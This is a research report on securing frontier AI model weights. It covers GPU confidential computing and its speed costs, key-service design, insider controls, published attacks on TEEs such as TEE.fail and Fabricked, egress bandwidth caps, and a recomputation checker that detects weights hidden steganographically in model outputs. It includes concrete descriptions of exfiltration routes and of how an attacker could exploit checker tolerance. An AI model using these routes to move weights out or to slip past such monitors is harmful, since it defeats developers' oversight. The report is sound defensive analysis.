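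A bigger gap in their analysis is the route the weights take to the GPU. Programs move weights through CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which is partly closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see that CUDA fetched the right encryption keys, but they had to mark the security of this route as unknown. Asad and Grunseid later provided some reassurance when they copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to its host and recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, as one would expect if everything crossed the link encrypted. However, they were studying speed, and they copied data off the GPU, whereas loading weights moves data onto it.

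A buyer therefore has to trust Nvidia and the CPU maker for a good deal, including the secrets burned into the chips, the closed firmware and the service that identifies genuine versions. Gu and colleagues also leave out attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside. Researchers have broken CPU protections several times, and a developer that relies on confidential computing has to install the fixes promptly.

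### From one chip to a whole rack

A trillion-parameter model runs across several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over fast links that Nvidia calls NVLink. Anyone who taps an unprotected link can read this traffic. It consists mostly of these results rather than weights, but an attacker who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle work out that layer's weights.

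On servers with eight Hopper chips, Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and their four switches to a single confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100's main memory is also unencrypted. The firewall blocks software from reading that memory, and physically probing it would be difficult because it sits in the same package as the processor.

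Blackwell, the next generation, adds encryption hardware to the links between GPUs. Nvidia lists support for up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 systems. According to an answer in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the links encrypt data at close to full speed. Asad and Grunseid found that direct transfers between B200s lost 11 to 18 percent of their speed, and that short messages took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. They also say that weights are encrypted in Blackwell's memory, as does *Confidential LLM Inference*, but neither tested this.

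Bounce buffers should eventually disappear. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an alternative in which the GPU joins the CPU's trusted area and the two exchange data directly over an encrypted link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues, but in June the direct route was still unavailable on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

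Nvidia's Rubin generation extends the protected boundary to a whole rack, in what Nvidia says is the first rack-scale TEE. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Such a rack could hold very large models without sending their intermediate results over unprotected cables. These are Nvidia's own descriptions, and the outside tests by Gu, Asad and their colleagues cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

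Large clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid studied, so data moving between servers has to pass through both servers' CPUs and their slower encrypted buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. It would matter most for training, which spreads one model over thousands of chips.

### How much speed it costs

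Nvidia advertises that confidential mode delivers up to 98 percent of normal inference performance. Asad and Grunseid came close to that figure in some tests and fell far short of it in others. They ran each workload on the same machine with confidential mode on and then off, using Intel's TDX and up to eight B200s.

| Model | GPUs | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
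| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same, but only 256 tokens out | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion) | 1 | Ten mixes of input and output length, patched software | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| In-house model (41 billion) | 8 | Training with 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| In-house model (about 43 billion) | 8 | Training | 11% |

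Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they also publish the high ones and explain their causes. The GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed, and almost all of the delay comes from communication.

One cause is the stream of commands from the CPU. Each command to start a piece of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it has to travel over an encrypted channel. A run of the Qwen3.5-9B model needed about 185 commands for each step, in which the model produces one token for every conversation it is handling. The extra time per step was therefore

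185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds.

This matches the measured rise from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can record a sequence of commands in advance and submit it as one. In a test program with 181 commands per step, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Qwen3-8B performed poorly for another reason. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard software had to wait for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. This comparison is fairer than the one between Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B in the table, because a larger model takes longer per step, so any fixed delay slows it proportionally less.

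Better software cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting the links between chips. The chips exchange the most data while they process a user's prompt, so the slowdown is large when answers are short and shrinks when the model spends most of its time generating text. Dividing MiniMax-M2.7 among four chips rather than eight also halved the slowdown, and the four chips still ran at 94 percent of the speed of eight.

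Results on Hopper are similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* found a performance loss of 4 to 8 percent on the H100, which shrank as the chip processed more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the loss was fairly stable across loads, but the larger of the two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests than it did without protection.

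For a large developer, tuning the software matters a great deal. If the whole $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 scaled with chip time, making up for a 3 percent loss of speed would have cost about $74 million, and making up for a 35 percent loss would have cost about $1.3 billion. Companies could plausibly accept a loss of a few percent, but a loss of a third would be hard to justify financially.

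### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

The 2025 paper sets out principles for a confidential inference service but leaves several choices to whoever builds one. The service relies on a small program that runs inside the TEE. This program fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, loads the model and answers requests. It contains no secrets, so the developer, the data centre's operator and ideally the customers can inspect its source code. Because the weights arrive separately, it can serve many models and does not need to change often.

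People also need to know that the running program matches the source code they inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic favour reproducible builds, in which two parties compile the same code separately and check that the results are identical. Without this check, an intruder on the machine that builds the program could add a few lines that send the decrypted weights out, and the hardware would correctly attest that the altered program was running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn against leaving old versions authorised. If engineers fix a flaw but the key service still accepts the old version, an attacker can run that instead.

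The hardest choice is where to run the key service. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient, because it may already recognise that company's TEEs. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt everything, and the cloud company could in principle do the same. Running the service on the developer's own machine, as in the example of the foreign data centre, avoids both problems, but the developer then has to secure the service and its network connection, and check the attestation reports correctly. The paper also suggests keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to load a particularly risky model.

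The most secure option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. According to the paper's interpretation, RAND's levels SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would have to run continuously and hold the key in encrypted memory. A power cut would then destroy the key. The developer could keep a backup of the key or the weights, but would then have to protect the backup too.

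The design also covers accelerators without their own TEE. A developer can attach such a chip to the CPU's TEE and block other programs from using the chip. Data then travels unencrypted between the chip and the CPU, and the authors say this approach "is not airtight".

Anthropic said the design was part of technology it was "researching and building", and gave weight security as one of two main reasons for the work. Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular. The paper describes a design rather than a running service, so it is not evidence that Claude's weights have this protection. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

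Other companies offer parts of the idea. The *Security Model* of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that hides customers' prompts and responses from the infrastructure operator. Cohere's stated purpose is to protect customers' data, which doesn't require hiding the weights from Cohere itself. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* outlines a way to ship a model as an encrypted software package that stays unusable until it reaches a TEE that has passed attestation.

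### Protection from the developer's own staff

In the example, confidential computing protects the weights from the data centre's operator, but the developer's employees still control the key service and approve the program that receives the key. An administrator who can edit the access policy can authorise another machine to decrypt the weights. An engineer who gets an altered program approved can make it write the weights to a file. Both could steal the weights without breaking any encryption or tampering with the foreign data centre.

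To stop such an insider, the developer has to divide these powers. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposes that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that employees ask a colleague for temporary access, giving a reason. A developer can also require a colleague's approval for changes to the key policy and for each new version of the approved program. The people who write the program should not be able to approve it alone, and logs of every decryption should be stored where the program's users cannot edit them. These controls may still fail if two insiders cooperate or one deceives the other.

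Even a perfectly secure inference service does not protect the original copy of the weights, which training normally produces unencrypted on the developer's own machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. A developer can harden the training systems and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as an encrypted copy exists, or it can train inside TEEs from the start so that no employee ever has direct access to the weights.

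Training inside TEEs would add roughly $50 million to $65 million to the cost of a run like Grok 4's, if the overhead were the 10 to 13 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured. The actual overhead would probably be higher, because they trained on a single server and so avoided the slow connections between servers. Researchers would also have to submit their experiments for approval, much as in the SL5 draft, and someone would have to check that the results did not contain the weights.

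A company can therefore truthfully say it uses confidential computing even if many of its employees could still copy the model. A customer or regulator would need to ask who can change the key policy, who can approve code, and whether an unencrypted copy still exists.

### Hardware that developers would like to have

Some of the hardware proposed for stronger protection already exists on a small scale. The strictest grade of the US government's standard for hardware security modules (HSMs) requires an enclosure that erases the keys when it detects an attempt to break in. Such an enclosure is practical for an HSM because the device is small and produces little heat.

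A tamper-responding enclosure around a whole AI server is still a proposal. Each B200 GPU drew about 960 watts in one of Asad and Grunseid's training tests, so eight produce nearly 8 kilowatts of heat, which alone would make the enclosure much harder to build. Coolant, power lines and network cables also have to pass through it, and technicians need to replace broken parts. Overly sensitive sensors would shut down expensive machines because of vibration or routine maintenance. Erasing a key would not make the model unrecoverable if the developer keeps another encrypted copy and can release the key again after an inspection.

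Another proposal is a chip that loads only authorised weights. Today's GPUs check the signatures on their firmware but run whatever model the user supplies. A future chip could also require the developer's signature on the weights, so a stolen copy would not run on a chip configured for somebody else's models. A thief could still use older chips or chips from another manufacturer. The check would also have to cover the software, because weights are only numbers and a program could load them as ordinary data.

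For general-purpose chips, someone would also have to decide who may sign weights. Researchers and companies constantly fine-tune models, and each change produces new weights, so requiring a signature for every version would give the signing authority a great deal of control over ordinary computing. Signing seems more practical for machines that a developer uses only to serve its own few models. RAND's proposed device, which would run a model without releasing its weights, would serve the same purpose.

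## Attacks on protected hardware, and the answers to them

A server's owner can open its case, and the makers of server processors do not promise to protect data from someone who does. In 2025, university researchers showed that this kind of physical attack takes less than $1,000 of equipment. In 2026, other researchers broke the protections on AMD servers using only software.

### What vendors promise, and what they leave out

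NVIDIA tells customers that confidential computing protects proprietary model weights during inference. In the company's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats the technology protects against. Their example is an interposer, a device that sits between a component and its socket and can read or change the signals. They promise that interposers on the server's memory, or on the link between CPU and GPU, cannot leak data. They exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the memory inside.

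Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, quotes an Anthropic post about confidential chats that says the TEE "includes protections against physical attacks". He found more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false.

The CPU makers promise much less than Nvidia. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone who reads memory chips after the machine is off, but that its threat model excludes interposers on a running machine. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers, and no protection if they alter data or restore old data. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the server's ordinary memory to the CPU makers, so Nvidia's promise about memory interposers depends on AMD and Intel, which do not promise that protection.

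This exclusion matters less to a developer that rents machines from a large cloud company it trusts to guard its buildings. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that confidential cloud services need this trust, which is why chipmakers and cloud companies offer them jointly. But a developer that sends its weights to a foreign data centre may suspect the operator itself, and the exclusion then leaves out the attack the developer most wants to prevent.

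### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Current server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt a TEE's memory deterministically:

C = E(K, a, m)

Here K is the key, a is the memory address, m is the data and C is the ciphertext, the encrypted form that reaches the memory module. The same data at the same address gives the same C until the key changes. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either 0 or 1 to one address. An attacker watching the connection sees only two ciphertexts, and once they know which stands for 1, they can read every later value without learning K.

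A safer design adds a number n that changes with every write, so that C = E(K, a, n, m). The processor also keeps check values that reveal whether data has been altered or replaced with an old version. Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), worked this way on personal computers, but it protected only a few hundred megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped this design for servers to protect up to a terabyte.

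Weights are a poor target for someone who can only watch ciphertexts. At one byte each, 16 weights fill a 128-bit block, which can take

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸

values, far too many to list and compare. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because a processor often handles them in small pieces that have few possible values.

### Three attacks with cheap equipment

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exploit this weakness. All of them require access to the server's motherboard.

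| Attack | Protections broken | Equipment | What it exposed | GPU attestation | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Contents of protected memory | No effect shown | Out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation reports | No effect shown | Out of scope |
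| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Passed without protection | Out of scope for Intel and AMD; Nvidia recommends physical controls |

Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that alters signals to give an attacker access to protected memory. In 2024 the same team broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and the chipmakers responded with software fixes. The researchers say the new attack has no easy fix because the weakness is in the hardware. Maintenance staff or a state surveillance programme could carry it out without leaving a trace.

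WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic, but that was enough to extract an attestation key. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key lets any hacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection.

Much the same group then built TEE.fail, which works on the processors that companies are installing now. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts. Goodin reports that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attack takes three minutes, after which the device can be removed permanently. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. An intruder would have to enter the building and also break into the server over the network, whereas the operator of a data centre already has both kinds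 of access.

TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. The researchers took Intel's attestation key from a fully updated machine and could then sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. Nvidia's reports do not identify the virtual machine a GPU is serving, so the researchers could present a report from somebody else's GPU as their own. They ran a language-model front end without any TEE, and it still passed Nvidia's checks.

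A developer's key service relies on the same kinds of report. If the operator of the foreign data centre could forge the CPU's report and borrow the GPU's, the service might send the operator the key to the weights. The encrypted file is already on the operator's disks, so the 32-byte key would let the operator decrypt the whole terabyte without setting off any alarm on outgoing data. Nobody has publicly shown such a theft of a commercial model. The researchers demonstrated their attacks on copies of other services, mainly ones connected with blockchains.

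In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. Intel keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and it told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of ownership. Nvidia said that physical controls, together with trust controls such as those in Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. This is only partly reassuring, since the researchers had just broken TDX.

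### Attacks on AMD through software

Two attacks from 2026 need no access to the building. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one of them, Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April. It exploits flaws in how AMD's server processors set up the routes to memory at startup. A malicious host can use it to read and change everything in a supposedly confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time.

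I think Fabricked is more troubling for most cloud customers than a cheap interposer. It is an attack by a malicious host, which SEV-SNP is supposed to stop, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover it.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used two flaws to extract a root secret from EPYC Milan, an AMD server processor from 2021. One flaw was in how the chip decrypts firmware, and the other was in the part that protects its permanently stored secrets. The chip uses this root secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports. Someone who has the secret can make a vulnerable machine's report show up-to-date firmware, so a developer can no longer rely on the firmware version in the report.

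Neither attack targets the GPU directly, but the confidential virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the model before loading it. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who takes over the virtual machine therefore also undermines the GPU's protection. An update may fix Fabricked, because the flaw is in the start-up process. A stolen root secret is harder to deal with, because the thief still has it after an update.

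### What leaks through timing, power and emissions

A side channel leaks secrets through a computer's behavior rather than through the data it sends. For example, an operation may take longer for some inputs than for others, draw more power, or emit a different radio signal. The pattern of memory use can also leak secrets, and encryption does not always hide it. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that, because only the data was encrypted, an attacker could follow which addresses a program used. A newer technique, TDXRay, lets a host trace the memory accesses of virtual machines running under Intel's TDX. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD treats such leaks as known and out of scope for its own chips.

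A model's architecture is usually the easiest part to recover this way, since different layers take different times and move different amounts of data. Recovering weights is harder but possible. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. Those were image-recognition networks with millions of parameters rather than a trillion, and the work predates the encryption that Nvidia now uses on the PCIe link. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a later attack, HyperTheft (2024), that extracted weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

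No public work shows anybody recovering a trillion-parameter model through a side channel, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that a side channel reveals 1,000 bytes per second without errors. A terabyte would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10³ bytes per second = 10⁹ seconds,

or about 32 years. A 32-byte key would take about 0.03 seconds. An attacker could watch many machines at once or settle for part of the model, but keys are still the more attractive target.

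Other studies that Gu and colleagues list exploited electromagnetic emissions, shared caches and weak separation between users of one Nvidia GPU. Most of them assume the attacker has direct access to the victim's GPU. A developer can largely avoid sharing a GPU with an attacker by renting whole GPUs, which is how Nvidia's confidential mode assigns them. That mode also switches off the chip's performance counters, disables a common debugging port and limits remote management tools to basic information about the card's health.

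Programmers can write cryptographic code so that its timing does not depend on the key. AMD recommends this, and it helps against many side channels. TEE.fail still took keys from such code, because it compared ciphertexts rather than times. Shielding is the usual defence against attacks that use radio signals. The draft SL5 standard requires it, but an ordinary data centre is unlikely to have it.

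### Weak links outside the chip

A TEE also depends on the companies that write its firmware and sign its certificates. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors insecurely checked the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that a chipmaker can update after sale. According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP.

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on what the key signs. With a chipmaker's firmware key, a thief could get altered firmware past the checks at start-up, but the firmware's fingerprint should still differ from the published one, so attestation might catch it. With an attestation key, the thief can report whatever fingerprint the developer expects, which is why the 2025 researchers targeted those keys.

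Supply-chain tampering is harder to detect from a distance. Someone could fit an interposer before the server is delivered or during a repair. The attestation reports cover firmware and settings, so they don't show an extra circuit board under a memory module. Nertney and Mandakolathur accept that trust has to begin before anyone switches on the machine, with hardware checks, restricted entry and vetted technicians.

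Attestation proves which program is running, but even an approved program may contain mistakes. If a carefully written request could make the inference software run an attacker's instructions, the attacker would be inside the TEE with the decrypted weights, and every attestation report would still be genuine. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a related mistake in many experimental GPU TEE designs, which do not properly clear memory before another program uses it.

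The small, inspectable program in the design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs is one answer to such mistakes. Gu and colleagues point out that most of Nvidia's own software for confidential computing remains closed, so outsiders cannot examine it. If the firmware were more open, outsiders would probably find more of its flaws before attackers did.

### Answers that exist today

The GPU is already better protected than the server around it, because its main memory is inside the chip package, while ordinary server CPUs keep their memory in removable modules. Gu and colleagues think that an attacker who opened the package would very likely ruin the chip.

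The link between the CPU and the GPU also has the safeguards that ordinary server memory lacks. Encryption uses a fresh number for each message, so the same data looks different every time. A tag reveals any change to a message, and both ends count the messages so that an old one is not accepted as new.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 server processors have an optional memory integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses lead to the same memory. It would not stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

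Software can hide some secrets in the meantime. TEE.fail suggests adding a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data so that a block never repeats. This doubles the memory required, which hardly matters for a 32-byte key, but a terabyte of weights would need two terabytes. Protecting only the keys would help, since they are the likelier target, but programmers would have to find every place where a key or part of one is stored.

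A developer can also refuse to send keys to machines it does not know. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Chuang and colleagues propose a list of individual CPUs in secure places, which would make a key stolen from any other computer useless to the thief. Some blockchain services are already introducing such checks. *TEE Anchor* has an organisation vouch for the machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a virtual machine runs in a known data centre.

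The list does not help if someone attacks a CPU on it. The operator of the foreign data centre could do that in its own building, so the developer would also need people it trusts to guard the machines. Locked cages, cameras and escorts for technicians are available now, but they are expensive and bring back the dependence on people that the TEE was meant to reduce.

Chipmakers can already revoke a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft. TEE.fail took its key from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and if an attacker leaves no trace, the chipmaker has no reason to revoke the key. If a whole generation of processors is vulnerable, as with Milan, the developer can refuse them all. This is a blunt measure, but the developer can take it without waiting for the chipmaker.

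### Which attackers the hardware still stops

Confidential computing still protects well against a hacker who breaks into a cloud company's systems over the internet, if the processors are up to date and have no unpatched flaw like Fabricked. It also stops other customers on the same machine, and administrators who can log in remotely but never enter the server room. Many real attacks happen remotely, so I would still use confidential computing for any valuable model.

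Protected hardware offers much less protection against someone who can physically handle the server. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack fits within the $1,000 budget of an amateur, the weakest attacker in RAND's classification. An amateur would probably lack the skill to use it, and would still have to get into a guarded building. A criminal gang could bribe a technician, and a state has people trained for such work.

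An operator already runs the servers, so it does not need to bribe anyone to steal the weights. A developer that does not trust the operator should not release the key on attestation alone. It could post its own guards at the servers, or send only models it could accept losing. Neither guards nor a list of approved CPUs would stop the government of the country where the servers are, which could order access to them. Goodin notes that it is unclear whether governments could compel even the big American cloud companies to attack their own TEEs.

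## Limiting how fast data can leave the place where weights are kept

A thief who gets past the encryption on a developer's servers still has to move the weights out. A frontier model's weights take up about a terabyte, while an answer to a customer takes up only a few kilobytes, so a developer can cap outgoing data at a rate that is high enough for answers but makes copying the weights very slow. Engineers call this cap an output rate limit or egress limit. It can stretch a two-hour transfer to several months, during which somebody may notice, but it doesn't make theft impossible.

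### How long a theft takes

The time T that a thief needs is

T = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, c is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and r is the rate, in bytes per second, at which the thief can send data out. At a thousandth of a gigabit line's speed, one uncompressed terabyte takes 93 days instead of 2.2 hours.

The required T depends on how fast the defenders react and how fast the model becomes outdated. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a very fast leak is over before anyone can step in. A leak lasting days or weeks gives a security team time to respond, and if it lasts months or years, the model may lose its value before the leak is complete. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, so a thief who needs half a year to copy a released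 model might do better to wait for a comparable free one.

The rescinded US export rule of January 2025 drew its line at six months. In the text that BIS published, any interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights in that time had to be a narrow API. For one terabyte without compression, the corresponding rate is

10¹² bytes ÷ (182.5 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A token is about four bytes of English text, so this is roughly 16,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 billion a day. If each user receives 2,000 tokens a day, the service reaches the threshold at about 685,000 users.

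| Outgoing text | Example | Time to move 1 TB | Time if the thief compresses by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MB a day | 10,000 users | 34 years | 8.6 years |
| 5.5 GB a day | 685,000 users | 6 months | 46 days |
| 80 GB a day | 10 million users | 12.5 days | 3 days |
| 1 TB a day | 125 million users | 1 day | 6 hours |

A company selling a specialised model to a few thousand customers could therefore cap its traffic far below the threshold without any of them noticing. A large commercial service has too much traffic to do this. Rinberg and colleagues, citing RAND, say that an inference provider's data centres often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day.

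Compression matters as much as the cap. With a compression factor of c = 4, the rate at which copying the weights out would take six months falls to about 16 kB per second, or 4,000 tokens per second, and the service reaches that rate at about 170,000 users. Ordinary file compression achieves little on weights, which look almost random, but a thief can round each weight to fewer bits. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 makes the weights four times smaller, often with a modest loss of quality. The terabyte model already uses only 8 bits per weight, so the same factor would leave 2 bits and probably a much worse model. A thief might accept that, or repair some of the damage with further training. The defender has to guess what value of c a thief would settle for, and the six-month test in the BIS text did not specify one.

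### Where the cap sits

The simplest way to cap outgoing data is a program on the server that counts bytes and holds back any over the limit. It costs little, is easy to adjust, and catches mistakes and careless insiders. But anyone with administrator rights on the server can switch it off, and an attacker who can copy weights out of memory will often have those rights.

It is better to enforce the limit on outbound data at a firewall or network switch outside the server than on the server itself, because an attacker who takes over the server does not automatically control the other device. This advantage disappears if the same administrator account manages both. Firewalls and switches also have software flaws.

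A separate device on the only line out of the protected network can be built without remote management, so that changing the limit requires physical access to the device. The line itself can also be built to carry only 512 kilobits per second. Even an intruder with full control of the servers behind it cannot then send data faster, and a terabyte takes 181 days. Such equipment has to fit the layout of the network and the building, so it belongs among the measures that Thiergart and colleagues want developers to plan years ahead.

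Engineers can also build a one-way link, typically an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An inward link lets a developer send code and data to the protected machines without letting anything out. This gives excellent protection, but the link cannot carry answers to customers. An outward link can carry logs or answers, and outsiders cannot use it to send commands in. It could also carry the weights out, so its data rate still needs a cap.

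Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the inference server and can alter every message it sends, so they place their defences on other machines. A separate API server handles all contact with the outside and keeps a log that nobody can rewrite. They also recommend a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which the data centre releases a message only in response to an incoming request. An intruder then needs an accomplice outside who keeps sending requests. If the developer also verifies the identity of heavy users, the accomplice risks being found.

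### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the limits as "preliminary" and lists them among more than 100 new security controls. Many of the other controls, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, follow practices that other security-conscious companies already use. Anthropic called the bandwidth limits more unusual and experimental.

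Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody detected the transfer. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in 2025. Anthropic also wrote that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits help it prepare for this. Setting the limits had an early benefit because engineers first had to find out which data was leaving and why, and this knowledge improved the company's ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

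Neither the report nor the shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, gives a rate or specifies whether software or separate hardware enforces it, so an outsider cannot calculate T for Claude. The ASL-3 standard behind the limits did not cover targeted state attacks or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

It is unclear how far the limits apply outside Anthropic's own systems. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers that the company ships Claude's weights to many data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's 2025 report says outside partners must have equivalent controls and gives examples such as multifactor login, audit logs and approval of access. The examples don't include limits on outgoing data, though the list may be incomplete.

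Later evidence about how the limits work in practice is mostly indirect. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, wrote in November 2025 that the company uses egress limiting, but they cite only its announcement from May. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on weight security, which is the natural place to look for later changes. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's offline monitoring still missed some employees and some usage on sensitive clusters. Monitoring is a separate control from the bandwidth limits, but slowing a theft helps only if someone is watching for it.

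### Checking answers against a recomputation

A cap on outgoing data cannot protect a busy service by itself, because customers may legitimately need a terabyte of text a day, and someone who controls the inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce how much an attacker can hide in each answer.

The server uses a random number to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. A trusted machine given the same random number can repeat the calculation and find which token the server should have sent. To hide data in its output, the server must sometimes send a different token.

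Honest servers also deviate a little. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which changes with the load. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2 percent of tokens had more than one plausible outcome for this reason. The checker has to tolerate these differences, and an attacker can exploit the tolerance. If the checker would accept any of A tokens at some position, that position can carry at most

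log₂ A bits.

With only one acceptable token, the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If one position in 50 has two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the average is 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token. A server that could send any token in the vocabulary would have a capacity of about 16 bits per token. This is a simplified model, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more ambiguous positions.

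Tests of the method covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. The checker sorted tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information that an attacker could hide to under 0.5 percent, slowing a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a terabyte of weights through about a terabyte of daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of one.

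The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. The rate applies to each token, so at the higher rate about five tokens in an honest 500-token answer would be wrongly marked as dangerous, compared with about one token in every 20 such answers at the lower rate.

The estimate of 200 days also depends on the thief being unable to compress the weights. Compressing them by a factor of four would cut the time to 50 days. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is 5 GB, close to the six-month rate in the table.

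Checking costs less than answering, because the checker already has the full text and can process all its tokens in parallel. A developer also need not check everything. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 includes at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The attacker must not be able to predict the sample, alter the log or influence the random numbers. The checking machine also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs protection too. It is easier to protect than the inference server because it only has to send out a verdict on each answer, which fits under a very tight cap on outgoing data.

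### When to raise the alarm

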